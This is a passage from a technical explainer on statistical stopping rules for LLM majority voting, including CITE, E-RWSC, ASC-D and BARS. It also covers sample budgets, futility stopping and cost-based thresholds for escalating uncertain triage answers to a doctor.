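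Ota and colleagues also found a gap in the guarantee. The bettors always back whichever answer is ahead, and they keep their winnings when the lead changes. The theorem covers runs in which the current leader is no more probable than its opponent at every round. But a wrong answer can be certified even if it leads only at the end, helped by winnings from bets on an earlier leader. They show that keeping a separate account for each combination of leader and rivals closes the gap but requires higher thresholds. In their simulations at a nominal 5 percent error rate, the original rule's false certification rate peaked at 1.4 percent, so the gap has so far appeared only in the proof.

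Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the average number of samples as

$$N \approx \frac{2\,(p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})}{(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. At 5 percent this gives 37 samples for a 70/30 patient and 600 for a 55/45 patient, in line with the betting figures above. Their measured savings were modest. On 500 competition mathematics problems, with a 10 percent permitted error and a limit of 100 samples, the rule drew 74.9 samples on average from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model. Accuracy was 62.2 percent, the same as with all 100. Presumably many problems simply ran to the limit.

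### CITE: a named target and the answers not yet seen

CITE, the method of Ota and colleagues, tests whether one named answer, the target, is more probable than every other answer, including answers that have not appeared yet. It splits the permitted error equally among its three parts, so at 5 percent overall, each part uses a threshold of 60 instead of 20.

The contest with the runner-up is the bet described above. Bettors with different stakes back the target against the runner-up, and their combined wealth must reach 60. Checking the other observed rivals is unnecessary because a bet against an answer with fewer votes always does at least as well.

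The lower bound on the target's probability uses a different bet. For each candidate value $q$, a bettor wagers that the target appears more often than $q$. When the bettor's wealth reaches 60, the test rules out $q$ and every smaller value. The lower bound $L_t$ is the largest value ruled out so far. If the target is "urgent" and the test has ruled out every value up to 0.45, the hospital can use 0.45 as the lower bound on the probability of "urgent".

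The bound on unseen answers, $U_t$, limits how probable an answer can be if it has not appeared in $t$ samples. An answer with probability $u$ stays unseen with probability $(1-u)^t$. CITE takes the smallest $u$ for which

$$\frac{(1-u)^t}{u} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{3}.$$

Dividing by $u$ lets the bound cover any number of answers, because it keeps each answer's chance of violating the bound below $\varepsilon/3$ times that answer's probability. The probabilities sum to one, so the total chance of a violation stays within $\varepsilon/3$. At a 5 percent error, an unseen answer could still have a probability of about 40 percent after ten samples, 18 percent after thirty and 7 percent after a hundred.

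CITE certifies the target when the contest wealth has reached 60 and $L_t$ is above $U_t$. Even if all the samples agree, CITE cannot certify the target before the seventh sample, because until then some unseen answer might still be more probable than the target.

The average sample count has an upper bound with two terms, one growing with the inverse square of the gap and the other with the inverse of the target's probability. Neither term depends on the number of possible answers. Ota and colleagues also prove that no rule with the same guarantee can avoid this dependence on the gap and the target's probability across all such distributions.

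### Emergency-room labels and scattered answers

Ota and colleagues tested CITE on several tasks, including ER-REASON, a benchmark of clinical reasoning in the emergency room. With Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, CITE certified the target in at least 98 percent of runs, after about 12 samples on average. A fixed-size test that divides its error allowance among the possible answers certified the target in only 11.1 percent of runs, even with 256 samples or more. The model's answers were highly concentrated, which is the easy case for any sequential rule. The Martingale Majority Certificate came within 5.4 percentage points of CITE at every sample budget, so the treatment of unseen answers added little on this benchmark.

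The target in those runs was the answer that led in the stored samples. When the researchers made the runner-up the target instead, the highest rate of false certification for any method was 5.2 percent, on ER-REASON with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. No method exceeded 1.2 percent on any other pairing of model and benchmark. The researchers attribute the small excess over 5 percent to chance among many comparisons.

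Certification takes many more samples when answers are scattered. In a simulation meant to resemble a moderately difficult question for a language model, CITE certified the mode in 54 percent of runs within 256 samples and in 93 percent within 512, stopping after about 234 samples on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate certified it in at most 0.2 percent of runs, even with 2,048 samples. On science-olympiad questions, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified roughly twice as many targets as the Martingale Majority Certificate at 1,024 samples. In two harder simulations, one with a near tie and one with very scattered answers, no method certified the mode in many runs within the sample budgets tested.

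The target's probability explains part of the delay. When the researchers varied this probability, p, with the gap held fixed, meeting the conditions on the lower bound and unseen answers took between 14/p and 20/p samples. A target with a probability of 0.25 would need 56 to 80 samples to meet these conditions, and one with 0.05 would need 280 to 400. A hospital avoids most of this delay if it asks for one label from a short list, but may not if it asks for free-text advice, even if doctors would agree that one recommendation clearly leads.

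### One bettor for each answer

CITE's guarantee holds only if the hospital names the target before it sees the votes that the test counts. Choosing the leader after ten votes and then testing it on the same ten voids the guarantee. The hospital could use a few pilot samples to choose the target and then count only fresh votes. If it chooses the wrong answer, though, the test will almost never certify anything. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a version that follows the current leader could keep the same sample bound.

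Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, remove the need for a target by giving each answer its own bettor, who starts when that answer first appears. It then does no harm if the leading answer changes, because no bettor inherits another's winnings. The first answer gets half of the permitted error, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never exceed the whole. If the permitted error is 5 percent, the first three thresholds are 40, 120 and 240 units. A separate model that rates the quality of responses helps to set the stakes. Inaccurate ratings slow the test but cannot break the error bound.

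The E-RWSC rule certifies that an answer has more than half of the model's probability. With two labels, this is the same as being the most probable answer, but with three or more it is stricter. If the model's answers for a patient split 40/30/30, the rule would not normally certify any of them, however many samples the hospital drew.

Singh and Chowdhury report that E-RWSC is more accurate than CITE and uses fewer samples on average, but their figures support the claim about samples only when the sample limit is small. On competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B and a limit of 24 samples, E-RWSC used 15.6 on average and CITE used 21.7. With a limit of 512, E-RWSC used 196 and CITE used 125. At that limit, E-RWSC certified 65 percent of the problems and CITE certified 86 percent, as one would expect, since E-RWSC requires an absolute majority and CITE requires only a lead.

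### Betting on the model's probabilities

Just before a model prints its final label, it computes a probability for each possible label, and the printed label is one random draw from these probabilities. An ordinary vote records only the printed label, though some systems can recover the probabilities too. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a run that ended with probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10 for options A to D.

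Their rule, ASC-D, uses the whole list of probabilities from each run. If a run assigns probability $\theta_u$ to "urgent" and $\theta_w$ to "can wait", the bettor's wealth is multiplied by $1 + b(\theta_u - \theta_w)$. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities equal the long-run vote shares, so the rule estimates the same mode. With $K$ possible answers, it stops when the bettor's wealth from backing the leader reaches $(K-1)/\delta$ against every rival, and nobody has to name a target.

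The number of samples saved depends on how much the runs agree about the probabilities. Suppose every run on the patient ends with 0.7 for "urgent" and 0.3 for "can wait". The bettor never loses, so it can stake almost everything and multiply the wealth by nearly 1.4 each time. Nine samples are enough, compared with nearly 40 when the hospital sees only votes. If every run ends with 0.55 and 0.45, 32 samples are enough, compared with about 600. At the other extreme, seven runs in ten put all their probability on "urgent" and three put it all on "can wait". The probabilities then add no information to the votes, so no samples are saved. A model that reasons at length and settles on an answer before printing it may be close to this extreme.

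Huang and colleagues compared the methods on multiple-choice exam questions with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They narrowed the gap by flattening the stored probabilities. The table covers the 90 of 120 questions where the top two answers kept their order and every method reached its target success rate.

| Typical gap | ASC-D | Same rule, votes only | PPR-1v1 | CITE, adapted to four known answers |
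|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 25 | 42 | 46 | 58 |
| 0.42 | 28 | 91 | 99 | 114 |
| 0.21 | 42 | 347 | 381 | 404 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 1,593 | 1,733 | 1,712 |

Flattening makes the runs resemble each other, which favours the method, so a hospital would probably save less than the lower rows show. With unaltered probabilities and a limit of 128 samples, ASC-D certified the mode in 90.8 percent of runs on the same model, compared with 88.7 percent for PPR-1v1. The advantage was much larger on Llama-3.2-1B, where the rates were 56.6 and 36.1 percent. The method also needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's probabilities, and Huang and colleagues tested it only on small open models.

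All these certificates concern the model's answers, not the patient's actual condition. In the comparison above, every method allowed a 5 percent chance of naming the wrong mode, and 71 to 73 percent of the answers were correct.

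## What to do when the sample budget runs out before the test decides

A hospital cannot keep sampling the model until the test certifies an answer for every patient. A sample budget adds a third outcome, in which the budget runs out before any answer has met the test. The simplest escalation rule is to send those cases to a doctor.

### The lead-of-four rule with a limit of 12 samples

Suppose the hospital uses the lead-of-four rule from Wald's test but stops after 12 samples. If neither answer has been four votes ahead by then, a doctor reviews the case.

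| True split | More probable answer accepted | Less probable answer accepted | Sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 99.99% | under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 70/30 | 77% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 55/45 | 38% | 17% | 44% |
| 50/50 | 53% for the two answers together | (equally probable) | 47% |

When the model is exactly tied between two answers, a doctor never sees 53 percent of the cases, because one answer gets four votes ahead by chance and the hospital accepts it. Reaching the limit is also weak evidence of a tie, because 70/30 questions reach it one time in five. If one case in ten is an exact tie and the rest are 70/30, about four in five of the cases the doctor receives are 70/30.

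A larger budget doesn't fix this. With a limit of 24 samples, only 2.7 percent of 70/30 questions go to a doctor, but only 18 percent of 50/50 questions do, because one answer has more time to build a lead of four by chance.

Statisticians have usually ended a capped test by forcing a decision. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) follows Wald's 1945 treatment, which accepts the hypothesis favored by the likelihood ratio at the last observation and recalculates the error rates. For a 70/30 patient, this means accepting the answer that leads 7–5 at the twelfth sample, or tossing a coin at 6–6. The chance of accepting the less probable answer rises from 3.3 percent without a limit to 8.1 percent with one.

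Wald also left an "indifference zone" between his hypotheses where the test controls no error rate. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses with Confidence Limits* (2010) explains that sample sizes in this zone become intolerably large, and that the zone should be narrow enough for a wrong decision inside it to have no practical importance. That condition fails in triage because a patient may be having a heart attack even when the model's votes split evenly, so the hospital's choice of label matters a great deal.

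Another option is to reallocate samples that easier questions don't need. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) sets one sample budget for a batch of questions, takes a few samples from each, and distributes the rest according to how well those first samples agree. This keeps the total number of samples predictable, which separate stopping rules for each question cannot do. It could suit a backlog of written enquiries, but not a single patient's question that arrives on its own, because there are no other questions to take samples from.

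### Testing directly for a small gap

If the hospital wants to know whether the model is split, it can use equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to decide whether two treatments differ by a negligible amount. The test starts from the hypothesis that the difference is large and checks for evidence against it. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) describes the guarantee as a limit on the chance of falsely claiming that the difference is small. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) gives an anytime-valid version based on betting.

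For votes on two labels, showing that the gap is below 0.4 takes two bettors. One bets against "urgent" having a probability of 70 percent or more, and the other makes the same bet against "can wait". The hospital declares a split once both have reached 20 units. If the true gap is 0.4 or more, at least one bettor is playing an unfavourable game, so the chance of a false declaration is at most 5 percent.

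Suppose both bettors choose the stakes that suit an exact tie. After $k$ votes for each label, with $m$ as the gap to be ruled out, each bettor has

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{1-m^2}\right)^{k}.$$

Ruling out a gap of 0.4 takes 36 evenly divided samples (18–18), ruling out 0.2 takes 148, and ruling out 0.1 takes 598. A budget of 12 is too small to show that the model is split, because even a 6–6 division gives each bettor only 2.8 units.

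The hospital also has to choose how large a gap still counts as small, and Koobs and Koning argue that such margins are rarely easy to defend. They would instead report the smallest margin the data support. For the 6–6 patient, the bettors above give a margin of about 0.63, so the doctor would learn only that the model's split is less lopsided than roughly 81/19.

This test limits needless review, because the error it controls is calling a question split when the model clearly favours one answer. For a hospital, the opposite error, accepting an answer when the model is split, is usually worse. The hospital can guard against it by accepting an answer only after the votes show a large enough gap and sending everything else to a doctor. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) tests in that direction, looking for evidence that an effect exceeds a practical threshold before reaching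 a maximum sample size.

A simple version requires a lead of eight within 12 samples. The hospital then accepts 4.5 percent of 50/50 questions, compared with 53 percent under the lead-of-four rule, but it sends 73 percent of 70/30 questions to a doctor instead of 20 percent. Questions at 95/5 are hardly affected, with 1.9 percent escalated. Twelve samples cannot reliably distinguish a 50/50 question from a 70/30 one, so the hospital has to choose between accepting more of the former and escalating more of the latter.

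### Stopping for futility

Sampling can also stop before the limit if a decision has become unlikely. Under the lead-of-four rule, a 5–5 count after ten samples leaves only two votes, too few for either answer to get four ahead, so the hospital can call the doctor at once. Li and Li use the same kind of arithmetic for their locked result and trace it to work on "curtailment" from the 1950s and 1960s.

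Clinical trials extend this to cases where success is possible but unlikely. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) defines conditional power as the probability that a trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data to come. A common rule is to stop the trial when conditional power falls below 20 percent.

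The assumed split of future votes can determine whether sampling continues. Suppose the patient's first eight votes split 4–4 and four remain, so all four must agree for the test to decide. If the true split is 70/30, as under Wald's hypotheses, the chance of that is 24.8 percent and sampling continues. If the hospital assumes that votes will keep splitting 50/50, the chance is 12.5 percent and sampling stops.

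Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend the first approach, using the effect the trial was designed to detect. Under this rule, a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting that effect keeps at least an 87.5 percent chance, even with continuous monitoring. Projecting the current trend instead, with six looks at the data, lowers the chance to 69.4 percent.

The main example is LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the lung cancer drug nintedanib. At about the halfway point, conditional power based on the current trend was 10.3 percent, and the monitoring board recommended ending enrolment for futility. Conditional power based on the planned effect would have been about 62 percent. The final analysis found a statistically significant benefit. Chance and a difference in how doctors assessed disease progression may also have contributed to the reversal.

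Forecasts of votes showed a similar weakness in Li and Li's data. They took grade-school mathematics questions on which the right answer had appeared but was not leading after eight of 16 votes, and forecast its chance of winning, using a separate set of 16 samples to estimate the model's probabilities. Small samples made the forecasts too extreme at both ends. The right answer won 5.5 percentage points more often than predicted when its forecast chance was below 5 percent, and 11.9 points less often when it was at least 50 percent.

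A mistaken futility stop in triage sends the patient to a doctor, which does less harm than abandoning a useful drug in a trial, so the hospital can stop early more readily. It can also override the futility rule. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) notes that a futility rule based on e-values need not be binding for the error guarantees to hold. Calling a doctor early cannot increase false acceptances, because the hospital then accepts no answer.

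Ortega‐Villa and colleagues distinguish a trial that cannot answer its question from one that reliably shows a treatment to be ineffective. One COVID-19 trial recorded only five relevant events among 558 patients, too few to support a conclusion either way. An HIV vaccine trial with more than 5,000 participants gave a clear negative answer. A case that reaches a limit of 12 samples without a decision resembles the COVID-19 trial. The doctor should hear only that the votes were inconclusive, because saying that the model is evenly divided would be a stronger claim.

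### BARS: answer, keep sampling or refuse

BARS, a stopping rule from Liu and colleagues (November 2026), takes a sample budget and a target error rate and returns either the most common answer or a refusal. A refusal means that BARS could not show that the remaining budget was sufficient, and the hospital can treat it as an escalation.

After each sample, BARS updates the estimated gap $\hat\Delta_t$ and subtracts a margin of uncertainty $w_t$ to get a cautious estimate. In the version used on real models, the margin is

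$$w_t = 2\sqrt{\hat\sigma_t^2/t},$$

where $\hat\sigma_t^2$ is the estimated variance of the gap for a single sample. If the cautious estimate reaches a chosen threshold, BARS prepares to stop early.

BARS keeps sampling until it gets a set number of identical answers in a row. It calculates that number beforehand, choosing the shortest run that keeps the calculated error within the target. When the run occurs, BARS returns the most common answer among all the votes so far, which may differ from the answer in the run. In simulations with a gap of 0.2 and 200 samples left, returning the most common answer instead of the answer in the run cut the error rate from 2.5 to 1.2 percent.

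If the cautious estimate has not reached the threshold by a set number of samples, BARS checks whether the rest of the budget could still be enough. With $N$ samples left, $K$ possible answers, a cautious gap estimate $d$ and a target error $p^*$, it continues only if

$$(K-1)\,e^{-Nd^2/2} \le p^*.$$

The left side is an upper limit on the chance that a vote of $N$ samples picks the wrong mode. If the condition holds, BARS uses the whole budget and returns the most common answer. Otherwise it refuses.

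The real-model experiments used a budget of 16, a threshold of 0.3 and a target error of 2 percent. With these settings, the patient whose ten runs split 7–3 has an estimated gap of 0.4 and a margin of 0.58, so the cautious estimate is zero. BARS would not stop early, and it would refuse if it ran the feasibility check at that point. An 8–2 split has a cautious estimate of 0.09 and also falls short. A 9–1 split has a cautious estimate of 0.42, which is enough to stop early.

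With this budget, the feasibility check can hardly ever succeed, because even a cautious estimate of 1, the highest possible, would require eight remaining samples. Liu and colleagues report that their experiments never used the branch that spends the rest of the budget, so BARS refused whenever the gap estimate had not reached the threshold in time.

### The proved mode and the practical mode

BARS has two versions that differ mainly in the margin of uncertainty. The proved version uses a wider margin that holds at every look, and it needs a known upper limit on the number of possible answers. It also chooses its run length by assuming the least favourable probabilities consistent with the data. In this version, the chance that BARS answers and names the wrong answer as the most probable is at most $p^* + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the margin fails.

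That is a limit on wrong answers as a share of all attempts. With both quantities at 5 percent, the limit is 10 percent, but if BARS answers only a fifth of the time, up to half of its answers could be wrong without exceeding it. The theorem also bounds the chance of refusing a question that BARS could have answered within the budget, but one term in that bound has no general limit and has to be estimated by experiment.

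The practical mode uses the narrower margin given above and has no proved error rate. One reason is that identical answers have an estimated variance of zero, so the margin vanishes after two matching votes. Requiring a minimum number of samples reduces this danger but does not remove it. In simulations with a budget of 200 and a true gap of 0.4, the practical mode answered 97.3 percent of the time, after about 39 samples on average. With a gap of 0.05, it answered 16 percent of the time and misidentified the most common answer in 26 percent of those cases, compared with 21 percent for a plain vote of 200 samples. BARS accepts few near-ties, and it accepts them when the early votes happen to look lopsided.

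The proved mode made almost no errors in simulation because it rarely returned an answer. With a budget of 1,000 and a gap of 0.4, it returned one 3.3 percent of the time. With a gap of 0.8, it always returned one but used 997 samples on average, mostly because the run length was chosen pessimistically. Choosing the run length from the estimated probabilities instead lowered the average to 90 samples, with no errors in 300 runs, but the theorem does not cover that version.

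### BARS on mathematics questions

Liu and colleagues tested the practical mode on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. They stored 16 answers to each of 80 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 80 competition problems from MATH. The ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals calculated from the counts.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 93.8% (85–98) | 82.5% (68–91) |
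| Accuracy of the 16-sample vote on all questions | 88.8% (80–94) | 73.8% (63–82) |
| Average samples, including refused questions | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| Refused questions that the vote had right | 10 of 15 | 26 of 40 |

The intervals overlap on both sets, and Liu and colleagues say the gain in accuracy is not statistically established. Newer models answer most questions of this kind correctly, so their shares of answered and refused questions would differ.

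About two in three refused questions had a correct majority answer. A reviewer would have examined 15 GSM8K questions to find five errors and 40 MATH questions to find 14. Reviewing the same number of questions at random would have found about two errors on GSM8K and ten or eleven on MATH. Disagreement was therefore a useful reason for review on GSM8K, the easier set, but only a little better than chance on MATH. BARS also accepted four wrong answers on GSM8K and seven on MATH.

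Early-stopping self-consistency, with a window of three identical answers, matched the full vote's accuracy on MATH with 6.0 samples per question. It saved more samples than BARS but could not refuse a question. If every refusal counts as an error, the accuracy of BARS falls to 76.2 percent on GSM8K and 41.2 percent on MATH, so BARS makes sense only where someone is available to handle the refused questions.

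### Why the required samples grow as the gap shrinks

Some questions will remain undecided under any rule with a small budget. Suppose the model's split is either 70/30 or 30/70 and the hospital only needs to find out which. With a gap of $\Delta$, each sample adds on average

$$\Delta \ln\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta} \approx 2\Delta^2$$

to the logarithm of Wald's likelihood ratio, in favour of the true hypothesis. A test with a 5 percent error in each direction needs an average total of at least 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by the gain per sample gives a minimum of 7.8 samples for a gap of 0.4, 33 for 0.2 and 132 for 0.1, the same inverse-square growth as for a fixed vote.

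With an average of at most 12 samples, no rule can achieve a 5 percent error when the gap is below about 0.33, even if the size of the gap is known in advance. Liu and colleagues prove the same inverse-square growth for two possible answers but do not give the constant.

Shah, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Mode Estimation with Oracle Queries*, extend the result to any number of answers. A rule that finds the mode with error at most $\delta$ for every distribution needs an average of at least

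$$\frac{p_{(1)}}{(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

samples. At a 5 percent error this is about 117 for a 55/45 split. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 15 and 5 percent, the gap is also 0.1 but the bound is only 32, because the difference between two small counts fluctuates less. The formula says little about what a particular rule will cost. For a 70/30 split it gives a minimum of nine samples, while the guarantee that Shah and colleagues prove for their own algorithm allows about 7,400.

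The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap when the test relies on votes alone. Huang and colleagues, who developed the ASC-D rule, cite theoretical work in which the number grows only with the inverse of the gap if a separate verifier scores the answers.

The proved mode of BARS needs far more samples than these minimums. The table shows how many it would need before it could first confirm that the gap exceeds 0.1. The calculations use up to ten possible answers, a 5 percent chance that the margin fails, and an estimated gap equal to the true one.

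| Gap, with two answers | Minimum if the gap is known | Betting test with the best stake | Proved mode of BARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (90/10) | 1.5 | about 9 | about 200 |
| 0.4 (70/30) | 7.8 | nearly 40 | about 2,000 |
| 0.2 (60/40) | 33 | about 150 | about 22,000 |

For the 60/40 patient, four requirements each multiply the cost by about four:

- Wald's test only has to distinguish 60/40 from 40/60. A rule that does not know the gap must also rule out a near-tie, which is half as far away.
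- BARS must show that the gap exceeds 0.1, which halves the distance again.
- The margin is twice as wide as for a single probability, because the estimates for the two leading answers could be wrong in opposite directions.
- BARS divides its error allowance among all possible looks, and by 22,000 samples this has made the logarithmic term in the margin about four times as large.

Together these raise the number of samples from 33 to about 8,400. Most of the remaining difference comes from allowing for ten answers and from slack in the bound.

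Some of this sampling is avoidable. The betting test is also valid at every look and needs about 150 samples, though it shows only that one named answer is more probable than another. Liu and colleagues suggest margins based on betting as an improvement. A hospital with a fixed budget could also reduce sampling further by planning its looks in advance. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation of a trial with 20 scheduled looks, a conventional design detected a real effect 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.3 percent for an e-process with the same permitted error.

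### What a small share of escalations saves

Near-ties are rare in many collections of questions, but they can use most of the samples. Two papers by the same researchers calculate how much is gained by leaving near-ties undecided. Both papers study an experimenter who uses noisy measurements to find the best of several options and may declare some cases inconclusive. They average over many cases whose difficulty follows a known distribution.

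In Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, the number of measurements $T$ is fixed. If the experimenter must always choose, the average error falls no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the budget can at best halve the errors. If a small share $\alpha$ of cases may be inconclusive, the error falls roughly as

$$e^{-\alpha^2 T/(8\kappa^2)},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how common near-ties are. Because $\alpha$ is squared, halving the permitted share of inconclusive cases means taking four times as many measurements for the same exponent. For a single case with a fixed gap there is no comparable gain, since its error already falls exponentially.

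The second paper lets the experimenter stop at any time. Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, show that for small $\alpha$ and permitted error $\delta$, the average number of measurements grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{\alpha+\delta}\left(1+\ln\frac{\alpha+\delta}{\delta}\right).$$

By this formula, lowering the permitted error from 1 to 0.1 percent takes ten times as many samples if every case needs an answer, but only about 1.8 times as many if a tenth of cases may be inconclusive.

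These results assume normally distributed measurements and an experimenter who chooses which option to measure next. The hospital has a single stream of votes, so the formulas give only a rough guide to its savings. They also take the share of inconclusive cases as given, and the right share for a hospital depends on how the burden of a review compares with the harm of a mistake.

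## Selective prediction: thresholds set by the costs of error and of review

In selective prediction, the decision in each case depends on the chance that the model's answer is correct and the cost of each possible action. Which answer the model gives most often affects the decision only by changing that chance.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models answer each question in MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right 79 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 68 percent. At a 5 percent error level, PPR-1v1 would have certified the mode in all these cases after ten matching votes.

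### The cost threshold

Let $p$ be the chance that the leading answer is right, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, $c$ the cost of a review and $q$ the chance that the reviewer decides correctly. Accepting the answer costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Escalating it costs $c$ for certain, plus $(1-q)L$ for the reviewer's own mistakes. The hospital should escalate when

$$c + (1-q)L < (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < q - \frac{c}{L}.$$

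*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one.

Suppose a review costs 30, a wrong label costs 1,000 and the doctor is right 95 percent of the time. The expected cost of a review, including the doctor's errors, is then 80, and the threshold is $0.95 - 0.03 = 0.92$. Accepting an answer with a 90 percent chance of being right has an expected cost of 100, so the hospital sends it to the doctor. With a 94 percent chance, the expected cost falls to 60, so the hospital accepts the answer.

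Chow's rule, from 1957, is the older version of this calculation. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) presents it with a loss of one unit for a wrong answer and a fixed loss for a refusal, whatever happens to the case afterwards. This in effect assumes a perfect reviewer. With the hospital's figures, it raises the threshold to 0.97, so the hospital would send the doctor some cases that the model is more likely than the doctor to get right.

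Rabanser warns that these costs are hard to specify. An error in $L$ has a limited effect on the threshold here. Doubling the loss to 2,000 raises it only to 0.935, and halving the loss lowers it to 0.89. Reviewer accuracy matters much more, since each percentage point of $q$ moves the threshold by one percentage point.

The two kinds of error can also carry different losses. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for telling an urgent patient to wait, but only 100 for rushing in a patient who could have waited. If the patient has a 46 percent chance of being urgent, "can wait" is the more probable label, but acting on it has an expected loss of 460. The expected loss is about 56 for a review and 54 for acting on "urgent", so the best choice is the less probable label. With these losses, the hospital should accept "urgent" once its probability passes 45 percent, and "can wait" only above 96 percent. A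 test that identifies the mode cannot produce this rule, because the rule sometimes accepts the less probable label.

### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases that the hospital accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk, because the newly accepted answers are less certain. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

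Suppose a model gives one answer for each of 100 patients, and 50 of the answers have a 99 percent chance of being right, 30 have a 93 percent chance and 20 have a 70 percent chance. The last column uses the costs above.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 8,000 |
| First group | 50% | 1% | 4,500 |
| First two groups | 80% | 3.3% | 4,200 |
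| All | 100% | 8.6% | 8,600 |

The threshold of 0.92 corresponds to the cheapest row. A hospital that required a selective risk below 2 percent would stop at half coverage and pay 300 more, because that target doesn't account for the reviewers' time or mistakes.

The curve depends only on how well the confidence scores rank the cases. Rabanser shows that rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the curve, so this kind of calibration cannot fix a poor ranking. The cost threshold, however, uses the scores as probabilities. If the system reported 93 percent for the third group as well, it would still rank the first group above the rest, but the hospital would accept all 100 answers and pay 8,600. The hospital needs past cases with known answers to turn votes into usable probabilities. Conformal methods use the same kind of data to derive guarantees.

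### Learning to defer

A single value of $q$ treats the doctor as equally good at every case. Learning to defer estimates the reviewer's accuracy case by case. In the standard form that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe, a system trains a classifier, which answers, together with a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case on. If review is free, the best rejector defers case $x$ when

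$$P(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

Charging for the review subtracts $c/L$ from the left side and gives the earlier threshold, with $q$ now varying from case to case.

Mou and colleagues credit Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with the first training method proved to lead to this rule. The method adds "defer" to the list of labels and rewards that choice whenever the expert got the training example right. The system therefore learns where the expert tends to be right as well as where the classifier tends to be wrong.

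Deferral can lower accuracy when the rule ignores the expert's strengths. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) paired a general image classifier with a specialist in dogs and tested them on pictures of other things. The classifier was right on 67 percent of these pictures and the specialist on 38 percent. Deferring the quarter of pictures on which the classifier was least confident lowered the combined accuracy to 62 percent, and deferring half lowered it to 54 percent. When three-quarters were deferred, choosing them by the classifier's confidence gave lower accuracy than choosing them at random.

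Deferring a small share of cases to a less accurate model may still help. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model with 92.7 percent accuracy deferred some cases to one with 87.5 percent. Deferring the tenth of cases where it was least confident gave 93.4 percent accuracy, a gain too small to be sure of, and deferring half gave 87.7 percent. A perfect choice of cases would have given 95.7 percent, so the second model was right on some cases the first got wrong, but the first model's confidence identified few of them.

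*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared learned deferral with deferral based on a classifier's uncertainty, using medical images. The two learned systems deferred the right images at first, but one got worse once about 15 percent of images went to the expert, and the other at about 40 percent. Three of the four uncertainty-based methods kept improving as they deferred more. A hospital with few records of its doctors' decisions may do better with the simple threshold and an accurate estimate of $q$.

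### Paying for another sample

The threshold is for choosing between accepting the model's answer and escalating it to human review, but the hospital can also sample the model again. Another sample is worth buying if the expected saving from a better decision exceeds its price. Backward induction solves this optimal-stopping problem by starting after the last permitted sample, when the hospital can only accept or escalate. The hospital finds the cheaper choice for every possible count, uses those results to calculate the value of drawing the last sample, and then moves back one step.

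With $V_n(s)$ for the lowest expected cost from count $s$ after $n$ samples, $p_s$ for the chance that the leading answer is right and $k$ for the price of a sample,

$$V_n(s) = \min\Big\{(1-p_s)L,\;\; c+(1-q)L,\;\; k + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n+1}(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the count after the next vote. The third option disappears at the sample budget.

Suppose four in five patients are straightforward, and each sample is right 95 percent of the time for them. For the rest, each sample is right only 40 percent of the time, so the model's most likely answer is wrong. The hospital does not know which kind of patient it has. The two labels are equally likely beforehand, each sample costs 2, and the hospital allows three samples.

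| Votes | Chance that the leader is right | Accept | Escalate | Draw another | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 94.2% | 58 | 80 | – | accept |
| 2–1 | 64.3% | 357 | 80 | – | escalate |
| 2–0 | 91.1% | 89 | 80 | 63 | draw |
| 1–1 | 50% | 500 | 80 | 82 | escalate |
| 1–0 | 84.0% | 160 | 80 | 68 | draw |

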